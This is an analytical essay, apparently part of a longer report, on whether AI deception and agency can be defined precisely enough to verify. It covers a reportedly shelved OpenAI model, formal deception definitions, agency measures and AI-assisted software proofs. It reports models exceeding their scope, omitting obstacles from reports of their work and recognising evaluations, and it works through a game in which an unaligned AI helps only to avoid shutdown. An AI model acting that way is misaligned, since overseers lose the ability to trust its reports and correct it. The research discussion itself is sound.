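Even with precise definitions, OpenAI would have had to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough to release. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. People can agree on what "scope" means and still have to choose how high to set that bar.

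Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the root cause of this behaviour, use training that rewards the correct behaviour, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The newsletter thezvi's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the developer's description of a model's tests and risks. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The MASK benchmark deliberately excludes omissions, so OpenAI's tests caught something that a narrower rule would have missed.

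OpenAI released the models anyway. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes good results harder to interpret. Someone who wants proofs could fairly say that OpenAI can only reject a model for failures its tests reveal. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that working definitions can stop a bad release, but it doesn't bound how much deception remains in the models that pass.

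### Proofs about simplified worlds

The case also includes criticism of formal guarantees. Andrew Dickson published a long critique in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She argues that the approach deserves serious investment but does not claim that it will definitely succeed.

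Hatfield-Dodds considers verification an important part of a portfolio, and he maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches automatically for inputs on which a program breaks a stated property. However, one of his objections is that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the actual model, and rounding causes real bugs.

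Ammann largely agrees, but thinks the objection misses the proposal. Guaranteed safe AI seeks guarantees about a formal world model, and checks an AI system's outputs against it before they can affect anything. In a comment under her post, Omohundro accepts that it is unlikely to be practical to verify a system like a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. He would extend the idea behind proof-carrying code to every solution the network proposes, and a gatekeeper would block any solution whose proof fails. This answers the point about weights well, because nobody would need to understand the AI that plans a robot arm's movements if a verified controller always stops the arm in time. But the gatekeeper needs a precise statement of what to let through, so the difficulty moves to the specification and the world model.

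Hatfield-Dodds makes roughly this complaint about the whole framework. He thinks a world model only shifts the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why each possibility would or wouldn't be a problem. Dickson argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will only concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing or about what a short circuit might do.

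Ammann replies that a model can be simplified and still be right. She wants world models that are *sound overapproximations*, meaning that they allow for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for more. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true without predicting the exact temperature, and that is enough to prove safety if the danger starts at 60. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against those on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any combination could help it get in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body.

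This weakens Dickson's argument, because a proof can be useful even if its representation is severely simplified. It doesn't show that sound models are available where people need them. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, which the engineers approximated with three imaginary springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error. She suggests monitoring the robot and switching to a backup controller if the real data drift away from the model. That is sensible engineering, but it is closer to a working definition than to a sound overapproximation, since it relies on the model being roughly right and on people noticing when it fails.

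The formal side defended its DNA example more successfully. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed provably safe DNA synthesis machines, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had never meant to prove that. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, and it makes the formal guarantee depend on an informal judgement, because the board decides what is safe without a formal definition of harm.

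Ammann responds to the concern about moving the problem around as Dalrymple and colleagues do, by saying that a world model makes explicit the assumptions every approach needs. But a good threat model also has explicit assumptions. With a formal model, a machine can also check what follows from the assumptions. This is valuable for an electrical grid, where the parts are well understood but interact in complicated ways. It helps less with deception, because people mostly doubt the assumptions themselves, such as what a user will take a sentence to mean.

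Dickson also objects that advocates of guaranteed safe AI promise failure rates of 0%, when rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal. Ammann calls this a false choice because guarantees vary in strength. A proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that there is at most a 1% chance of a component getting hotter than 15°C. She fairly corrects Dickson's account of the guaranteed safe AI paper, although the weakest kind of guarantee she lists, an estimate that only converges with more computation, is not strictly a guarantee. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper better, since they did ask for proof that an AI "never lies".

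### Where a specification can be written

Ammann responds to the objection that nobody can write a good enough specification by arguing that AI tools can look for gaps in it and people can inspect it. She adds that a specification can list the conditions a system must not enter in one setting, which is much easier than describing everything people value. If a simpler backup can always take over in time, engineers don't have to prove that an advanced controller is safe, only that the system stays recoverable for the next few steps.

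The backup idea works well for the robot arm, because an untrusted AI could plan every movement as long as the controller takes over while there is still room to stop. But "recoverable" means that the system can get back to a safe condition, so somebody still has to define which conditions are safe. None of these answers does that for deception. AI tools can find cases where a proposed rule gives a strange result, but people would still have to agree that it is strange.

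Ammann writes that she does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". She recommends it for areas such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, where the science is solid and individual people's choices matter less. Excluding chatbots is a large concession in a debate about deception. If she is right, chatbot developers will have to rely on working and operational definitions for now, even if guarantees succeed in other areas.

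Her plan addresses deception without defining it. She worries that some systems may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology, so she proposes to contain them and restrict what they can communicate. If a system must prove both that its solution to a problem is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only choose whether to give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. When a problem has several correct solutions, she would limit how much information the choice between them conveys. For example, 1,023 acceptable solutions plus the option to refuse make 1,024 possibilities, or 10 bits.

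An ordinary conversation far exceeds any such limit. A 100-word reply with two acceptable options for each word could carry 100 bits. The limit therefore protects people from manipulation mainly by preventing conversation. That is reasonable for a dangerous system that designs power grids, but not for an assistant.

Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment under Ammann's post. He complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood areas that exclude natural language when they argue that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it matters. He acknowledged that the two claims often come from different people, but the mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who makes both. Much of the evidence that testing is inadequate comes from general-purpose assistants, such as users bypassing ChatGPT's safety precautions within a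 day, and a proof about a supply chain does not prevent such failures.

Ammann's best response is that closed areas matter because a rogue AI would have to attack through them. Formally verified software already exists, including a small operating-system core called seL4. Building seL4 took a great deal of labour, but AI is getting better at proofs. Ammann reports that success on one theorem-proving benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year. If critical software had no exploitable bugs, a deceptive AI could do less damage, whatever it told people. One commenter in the thread replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. That seems too dismissive, since better security would limit the harm from systems nobody has managed to make honest. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be done within Ammann's limits. If the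 fraction is small, most AI systems will operate outside them.

Some of Hatfield-Dodds's other criticisms are less convincing. He wrote that monitoring a system in use would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring can reveal when the world model behind a guarantee has stopped being accurate, as when an arm's brake wears out. He also called the programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the guaranteed safe AI paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way. It is early to dismiss the programme, but the lack of a demonstration is a good reason not to make other safety work wait for it.

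Omohundro's comment contains the strongest reply from the formal side. He repeats his view that powerful AI will exploit systems that lack a safety proof. He also blames today's insecure software partly on experts who preferred "sloppy" engineering, especially three computer scientists who argued in 1979 that ease of verification should not dominate programming language design. He thinks their paper set the field back by decades. He may be right about software, but programmers can often say exactly what a program should do, and nobody can yet say exactly what makes a conversation honest.

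## Whether deception and agency can be defined precisely enough to verify

Researchers have written exact definitions of deception and agency, and in small games a program can check whether one agent deceives another. Verification is much harder for language models because each definition requires the verifier to start with information such as what the system wants or what its listener believes, and much of this is missing for a chatbot. The definitions also classify some systems differently, so a proof under one would not hold under another.

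### Deception in a structural causal game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They then define each part mathematically. Sahbane and colleagues applied essentially the same mathematical definition to weak and strong signallers.

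In the diagram of a structural causal game, arrows show what depends on what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might see, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff. The policies and the outcomes of chance events determine everything else in the game, so a verifier can change one thing, rerun the game and see what each agent would have done. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention entirely through such reruns, so they don't have to claim that an AI has a mind.

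Let S be the signaller and T the target, with decisions Dˢ and Dᵀ, and let φ be a proposition about the game.

An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. Formally, its decision D satisfies D = D[φ known true] and D ≠ D[φ known false], where the bracketed terms are what the agent would do in a rerun where it learns whether φ holds.

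S intends to bring about Dᵀ = d if πˢ ≠ πˢ[Dᵀ fixed at d], meaning that S would have chosen a different policy if T had been certain to do d anyway.

S deceives T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

A game about shutting down an AI shows how these work together. It comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. An AI is aligned with its human overseer (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. The AI knows which. It chooses whether to help people (Dˢ = 1) or not (Dˢ = −1). The overseer sees only this choice, and either leaves the AI running (Dᵀ = 1) or shuts it down (Dᵀ = −1). The payoffs are:

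Uˢ = V·Dˢ + 10·Dᵀ for the AI, and Uᵀ = V·Dᵀ for the overseer.

An unaligned AI gets −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps and stays on, but 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses and the overseer shuts it down. In one equilibrium, the AI therefore always helps, and the overseer shuts it down only if it doesn't. Suppose the AI is unaligned, and let φ be "the AI is aligned".

- The overseer leaves the AI running. It would do the same if it knew φ to be true, and would shut the AI down if it knew φ to be false. So the overseer believes φ, and φ is false.
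- If the overseer were certain to leave the AI running, an unaligned AI would get 9 for helping and 11 for not helping, so it would stop helping. The AI therefore intends the overseer's decision.
- The AI helps whether or not it is aligned. Its behaviour doesn't respond to φ, so it does not believe φ.

The definition classifies this case as deception. But an AI that always helps gives the overseer no evidence about whether it is aligned, so the overseer should still give φ a probability of exactly 50%, and either decision has an expected payoff of zero. Under the definition, the overseer counts as believing the AI is aligned because it broke this tie in the AI's favour. An equally uncertain overseer who broke the tie the other way would count as believing the opposite.

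This happens because Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance, meaning acting as if one were certain. By this rule, someone who takes an umbrella because of a 30% chance of rain believes it will rain. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise. The difference matters a lot for chatbots, since people often act on advice they only half trust.

The condition on the signaller's own belief is meant to exclude honest mistakes, but it can fail to do so. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time makes an honest mistake when he calls an out ball in because he saw it in. He could make the same misjudgement after someone has bribed him to call every ball in, even if he would otherwise prefer to call what he sees. His call would then no longer depend on what he sees, so he would fail the test for believing that the ball was in, and the definition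 would count him as deceiving the player about a ball he honestly misjudged. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a speaker who knows a statement is false from one who would have made it regardless. Ward and colleagues accept that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition does not refer explicitly to beliefs. Under it, S has an incentive to deceive T about V if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, that incentive would vanish if T could observe V, and T would decide differently after observing V. It gives the same result for the shutdown game. But the 2022 definition was meant to cover an AI that misleads people as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, whereas the 2023 definition includes intention partly to exclude side effects. The same three people changed how they treated side effects within about a year. Such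 changes are normal in research, but a developer who had proved something about the first definition would have had to start again.

### Checking the definition by program

Sahbane and colleagues also built their check into the training of simple agents. In one of their games, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to the target, who then bets on what the signaller saw. One time in ten, the signaller earns more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the number was 2). The signaller's best policy is to lie then, and the target still does best by trusting it. When trained without a safeguard, the signaller learned to deceive.

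One remedy removed the signaller's influence on the target during training. This prevented deception, but the signaller learned nothing useful, because it could only score by influencing the target. A second remedy, called shielding, ran the deception check on each new policy and kept the last honest policy if the new one was deceptive. Shielding produced the best honest policy.

The check amounts to a proof because it covers every possible outcome of the chance events. Covering them all is easy when there are six, but Sahbane and colleagues warn that it might become intractable in realistic problems. Those problems could require random sampling, which would make the check a test rather than a proof.

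The program also checks only one proposition at a time. Ten yes-or-no facts about the world give 1,024 possible situations, and 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) propositions about which situation holds. A developer could check the few propositions that users care about most, but somebody would have to choose them, and a model that misled people about anything else would still pass the check.

### Benefit, error and inner states

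The 2025 survey *AI Deception* gives a definition that leaves out intention and looks at who gains. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

- the action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief;
- the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own.

The third condition requires a verifier to find out what the signaller believes, even though the survey presents the three conditions as a way to detect deception from its effects without presupposing mental states. The condition also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Suppose a model recommends a safe medicine for profit while wrongly believing it is dangerous. The three conditions count this as deception, but Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't, because the receiver doesn't form a false belief.

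Taken literally, the conditions also include some accidents. All three hold if a user misreads an honest answer and then does something that happens to benefit the model. The survey addresses a similar problem with hallucinations by offering three signs that a false statement is strategic: it becomes more likely as it benefits the signaller more, it recurs in similar contexts, and changing it changes what the receiver believes and does. Experimenters can look for all three signs, so they are more useful in practice than the definition alone. But the first sign still requires a measure of what benefits a language model, and the survey's examples, such as continued use and positive evaluations, seem to benefit the developer at least as much.

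In the draft paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that definitions of deception that don't refer to the deceiver's beliefs and desires confuse deception with error. For example, a model's training data might include forum threads claiming that Unicode has a seahorse emoji, and the model might represent this as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model says it exists and links to a thread. A statement is deceptive under one behavioural definition if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The model's answer meets this definition, but it looks like an honest mistake.

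Thormann defines weaker versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires, that are less controversial to attribute to machines. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q are states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that a sufficiently different g-belief or g-desire would lead to different behaviour. A table has neither, but a thermostat has both in a very limited form, because its temperature reading and target setting can vary separately and together determine whether the heating comes on.

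An entity E then strategically deceives an agent A if:

- E's behaviour causes A to g-believe a falsehood p, or prevents A from learning that p is false;
- E g-believes that p is false;
- E behaves this way because it g-desires that A believe p and g-believes that the behaviour will achieve this.

This handles the bribed umpire correctly, because he thinks the ball was in. It also excludes a model that flatters people only as a trained reflex. The drawback is that the second condition also excludes a model that calls a product safe because that sells, but has no view about whether it is safe. Ward and colleagues' definition would count that model as deceptive if the product is unsafe and the customer believes the claim. A developer who wants to prevent harm to customers probably needs the broader definition, while someone looking for scheming might prefer Thormann's.

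Thormann's definition is hard to verify because it depends on the function of states inside the network, meaning what they came to exist for through design, training or some other selection process. Two identical networks could therefore get different verdicts if the same states had arisen in them for different reasons. There is some evidence for candidate states. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can often identify which statements it represents as true, and in one experiment, replacing the activity produced by an instruction to lie with that from an instruction to be honest made models answer honestly. According to Thormann, researchers have yet to establish whether models represent the effect of their own words on a listener's beliefs, and whether such representations drive what they write. Researchers could test this by locating the representation during a deceptive answer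 and disrupting it.

### Agency as adaptation

All of these definitions of deception assume that the system has something like a goal. Sahbane and colleagues rely on a test for agency introduced in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), under which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that blocks a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

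In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips the opposite way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters repeatedly put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese learns to go left.

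Adapting to the cheese isn't enough, since something could change along with the cheese for unrelated reasons. So Kenton and colleagues add a second experiment in which the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse had been choosing to get the cheese, it should now stop responding to the cheese's location. A further experiment shows what the mouse values. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so it valued position only as a way to get cheese.

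Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and goals, given five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change. Another is that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, and that the agent can find out about the change. They also assume that somebody has already chosen the variables and knows how to measure and set them. They suggest using the method in simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

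After training, developers usually freeze a system's policy, and a frozen policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the process of training a system by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the trained system generally is not. They treat a thermostat the same way. An existing thermostat won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

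Language models are hard to classify as agents or non-agents because their behaviour depends on what they read. Kenton and colleagues call humans clear cases of agents and note that one can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. A model with frozen weights can also act differently after reading that message, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether a prompt counts as informing it.

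Deception raises the same difficulty. To establish intention under Ward and colleagues' definition, a verifier has to know what the model would do if the user's decision were already certain. Developers could retrain the model in a setting where the decision is certain, but each question would need a new training run. They could instead tell the model that the user will agree whatever it says. This requires no retraining, but it is unreliable because current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may not believe what they are told.

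### Agency as a quantity

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead of a yes or no. They take up Daniel Dennett's idea that it is justified to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best prediction based on a candidate goal with a purely random guess:

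MEG(π) = max over π* in Π of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | I) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum covers the system's decisions. For each one, D is what the system does, I is the information it has and k is the number of options. E is the average over the system's behavior under its policy π. The set Π contains the policies used as predictions. For every level of success at the candidate goal, it includes the policy that achieves that level on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Because Π covers every level, a system doesn't have to be competent to count as having a goal.

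If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8", which has an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. It is zero for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, but MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign to the measure would distinguish the two.

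The measure has some properties a verifier would want. Doubling every payoff leaves it unchanged, and a system cannot score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they add up over decisions. A system that makes 100 independent two-way choices and favours the goal only 55% of the time scores about 0.50, well above the mouse's 0.19. A rule such as "goal-directedness must stay below 0.2" would therefore be much stricter for a long task than for a short one.

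The score also depends on which goals the verifier tests. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for seeking cheese and the maximum of 0.69 for going left. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to whole classes of possible goals, which could help with a recommender system suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. If the class is too narrow, it may miss the real goal. If it includes a goal that rewards exactly what the system does, any system that behaves predictably enough gets a top score.

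MEG and the adaptation test also give conflicting results. If we treat the rock's size as a decision and "the pipe is blocked" as the candidate goal, a rock with the only size on the list that blocks the pipe gets the highest possible MEG score, although Kenton and colleagues use the rock as an example of something that is not an agent. They had already raised this kind of objection to an older measure based only on what a system actually does. A frozen model that reliably pursues a goal may also score highly on MEG, but it generally fails the adaptation test. Here MEG seems closer to what worries people, since such a model can do damage without adapting. The adaptation test is more informative about what happens after overseers block one of the model's routes to its goal.

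*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out a guarantee, because MEG has a definite value once the variables and the list of candidate goals are fixed. But the list then becomes one of the guarantee's assumptions. An engineer can measure how far a robot arm coasts after an order to stop, but no similar measurement shows that a list of possible goals is complete.

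### What a verifier needs

These definitions need different things, and the supply for language models is uneven.

| Input | Definitions that need it | Situation for language models |
|---|---|---|
| The system's policy | All, directly or through samples of behaviour | Available: with the weights, a developer can compute the probability of any next piece of text, though not for every possible context |
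| A list of variables and options | Ward and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues | Fairly clear for commands to a computer, largely a matter of choice for open conversation |
| A causal model of what outputs do | Ward and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues | Often available for software, missing for readers |
| A utility function | Ward and colleagues (the actual one), MacDermott and colleagues (one or more candidates), *AI Deception* (a measure of benefit) | Developers know the training reward, but not whether the trained model pursues it |
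| Behaviour in an altered world | Ward and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues | Expensive through retraining, unreliable through prompts |
| The deceiver's beliefs | *AI Deception*, Thormann | Candidate internal states, with no agreed test for whether they are beliefs |
| The target's beliefs | All the definitions of deception | Missing for most users, though researchers can ask some of them |
| The reason an internal state arose | Thormann | Mostly unknown |

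When Dalrymple and colleagues considered a rule against giving advice that the system believes to be harmful, they lacked the input in the table's row on the deceiver's beliefs. Ward and colleagues' approach avoids needing that input by inferring beliefs from behaviour, but it needs the input in the row on altered worlds. The choice of definition therefore affects which input is missing, but every definition of deception in the table lacks at least one.

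The gaps are smaller when no person is involved. Suppose a coding agent reports to an automated grader, and we want to know whether the agent made the grader believe that a test had passed. Because the grader is a program, a verifier can rerun it with the true result and see whether its decision changes. That settles Ward and colleagues' condition on the target's belief for any given report, without a theory of human psychology. The agent's commands also mostly affect a computer, which engineers can model or copy. The agent's intention is still difficult to verify, and there are too many possible reports to check individually. Even so, a guarantee against deceiving automated overseers looks much more feasible than one against deceiving people.

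### Three possibilities for a specification

Safety properties fall into three categories. A property is formally specifiable if someone can write it down mathematically and a computer can then check it. It is "informally" specifiable if someone can write it down but no practical computation can check it. That name is slightly misleading, since the statement may still be mathematical. A property is not specifiable at all if nobody will ever manage to write down what people want.

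In small games, deception can be defined precisely enough to verify, as Sahbane and colleagues' program demonstrates. The same is true of agency in simulations that meet Kenton and colleagues' assumptions or that come with a list of candidate goals. For a language model talking to a person, formulas for both exist, but nobody can currently fill in the listener's beliefs or the model's goals, or check all the cases.

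It is harder to say whether the everyday concept of deception is in the third position. The tie-breaking overseer and the bribed umpire show that one definition departs from ordinary usage, and someone could revise it. "Deception" might cover several things, such as lying, indifference to the truth and misleading by accident, each of which could have its own definition. A developer could then specify the ones that matter for a given product without defining "deception" itself.

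More definitions would do little to move deception by chatbots from the second position to the first. That move depends mainly on finding out what a model believes, predicting what its words will lead people to believe, and covering far more cases than a program can list. Precise definitions help researchers know which of these quantities to look for.

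## Whether guarantees need definitions of deception and agency at all

A developer may not need to find out what a model believes, or what its users will come to believe, if a simpler property keeps people safe whatever the model is trying to do. Taking this approach means rejecting claim (b), that a guarantee for advanced AI has to involve deception, agency or harm. The approach became more attractive in 2026, when AI made proving things about software much easier. It is harder to apply where a system can do harm just by talking to someone.

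### Limits that don't depend on intentions

The owner of a small firm might worry that the AI agent handling her bills will trick the bank into paying a stranger. Nobody can prove that the agent never deceives anyone, but she could ask for a proof that no payment leaves the account without a signature from her key, which is stored on a device the agent can't read. This property is stated only in terms of payments and keys. If it holds, even a scheming agent can't move money without her signature.

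Meeting a specification like this is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The verifier proves that B, the set of everything the system might do, lies inside P, the set of behaviours the specification allows. If P doesn't overlap with H, the set of harmful behaviours, then nothing in B is harmful. The specification's writers can choose a P that stays well clear of H without defining H's exact boundary. But P then excludes some harmless behaviour too; for example, the agent can't pay an urgent, genuine bill while the owner is asleep.

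The proof covers only the first step, that B lies inside P. Whether P overlaps H depends on what counts as harm, so people have to judge it unless somebody defines harm formally. This is the validation problem again, but usually in a milder form, because the owner can list the ways she knows of losing money and check which of them the signature would not prevent, without settling what deception is.

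Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it can also help to state the property for a whole system. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image show a pedestrian, so "the network correctly recognises pedestrians" has no formal version to prove. But a car's position and speed are numbers, so an engineer could require that the car can always stop within the distance that its range sensors show to be clear. At 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking. It may therefore keep that speed only while at least 15 metres are clear. The car will then stop even if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a litter bin. The proof still needs a world model that limits how suddenly someone can step into the clear stretch, and the car will also brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

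The same approach works for some deception by AI agents. Instead of proving that a coding agent reports its test results honestly, a developer could have a separate program run the tests, and prove that no code reaches users unless that program records a pass. A false report from the agent then has no effect on the release. The agent could still write bad code that the tests don't catch.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with another property of this sort, that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. It applies equally to human intruders and superintelligent programs. But an AI that talks an employee into revealing a password can then log in with valid credentials, without violating the property.

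### What researchers proved in 2026

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures, into specifications.

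EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that when the program starts at any of the 239 entry points with an input smaller than 64 MB, it exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so a fuzz test can never try them all, but the proofs cover every one.

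RBC-Ukraine reported that a separate tool called Rocq checked the proofs. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Anthropic stressed that verified software can still have bugs outside the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The proofs cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for a processor design called RISC-V and running in a mathematical model of Linux.

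The property is weak, because a decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy it unless the original fuzz test included an assertion about the output.

In November, Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of a narrower target, the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The proofs cover libsignal, the protocol's standard implementation, compiled for one type of processor and Linux, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. The verified properties are message confidentiality, authentication, and protection after certain compromises, which is possible because the protocol keeps changing its keys. A thief who steals one key can't work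 out earlier ones from it, and fresh exchanges can make later messages secure again once the thief has lost access.

The proof is over three million lines long according to the announcement, and about 6.5 million according to Libnanews, but nobody has to read it because a program checks it. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the properties and describe how the machine works, and assume that the low-level cryptographic components satisfy their contracts.

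Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This was a good check on the specifications, since one that was too weak would have let the bugs through, but it doesn't show that they would catch every other kind of flaw. Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) quotes a *Wired* report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the portions of the current code it examined.

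The proof of Signal's encryption protocol supports a narrower claim than "Signal is safe", which is how Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* interprets it. The proof doesn't cover the whole app or the phone it runs on, and an intruder who keeps access to the phone's secrets can defeat the protection. Someone can also use Signal to lie to a friend without breaking any of the proved properties.

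Neither project verified an AI system. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, comes closer. It produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model a company serves to customers is the one the evaluator tested.

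Hatfield-Dodds objected that a model's weights are intractable to reason about. FlashProve avoids this because its proof only has to cover one calculation that has already happened, not every reply the model could give. In tests on a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) took about 17 seconds, but producing proofs had an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving. The developers also don't promise that their paper, their formal description of the protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to check this by hand.

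FlashProve provides a guarantee about an AI system, and it rules out one kind of deception, in which a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. But the proof shows only which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply is a lie.

### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

Cost is no longer the main obstacle to verifying cryptographic software. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of verified code. Inc. Russia reports that another AI tool completed a Signal verification project in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months.

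In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficulty has therefore moved to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. But an experiment by Anthropic supports it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers took code containing 21 known logic bugs (places where the software broke a rule it was supposed to follow) and asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to find them by several methods, including informal proofs that the code was correct.

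| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

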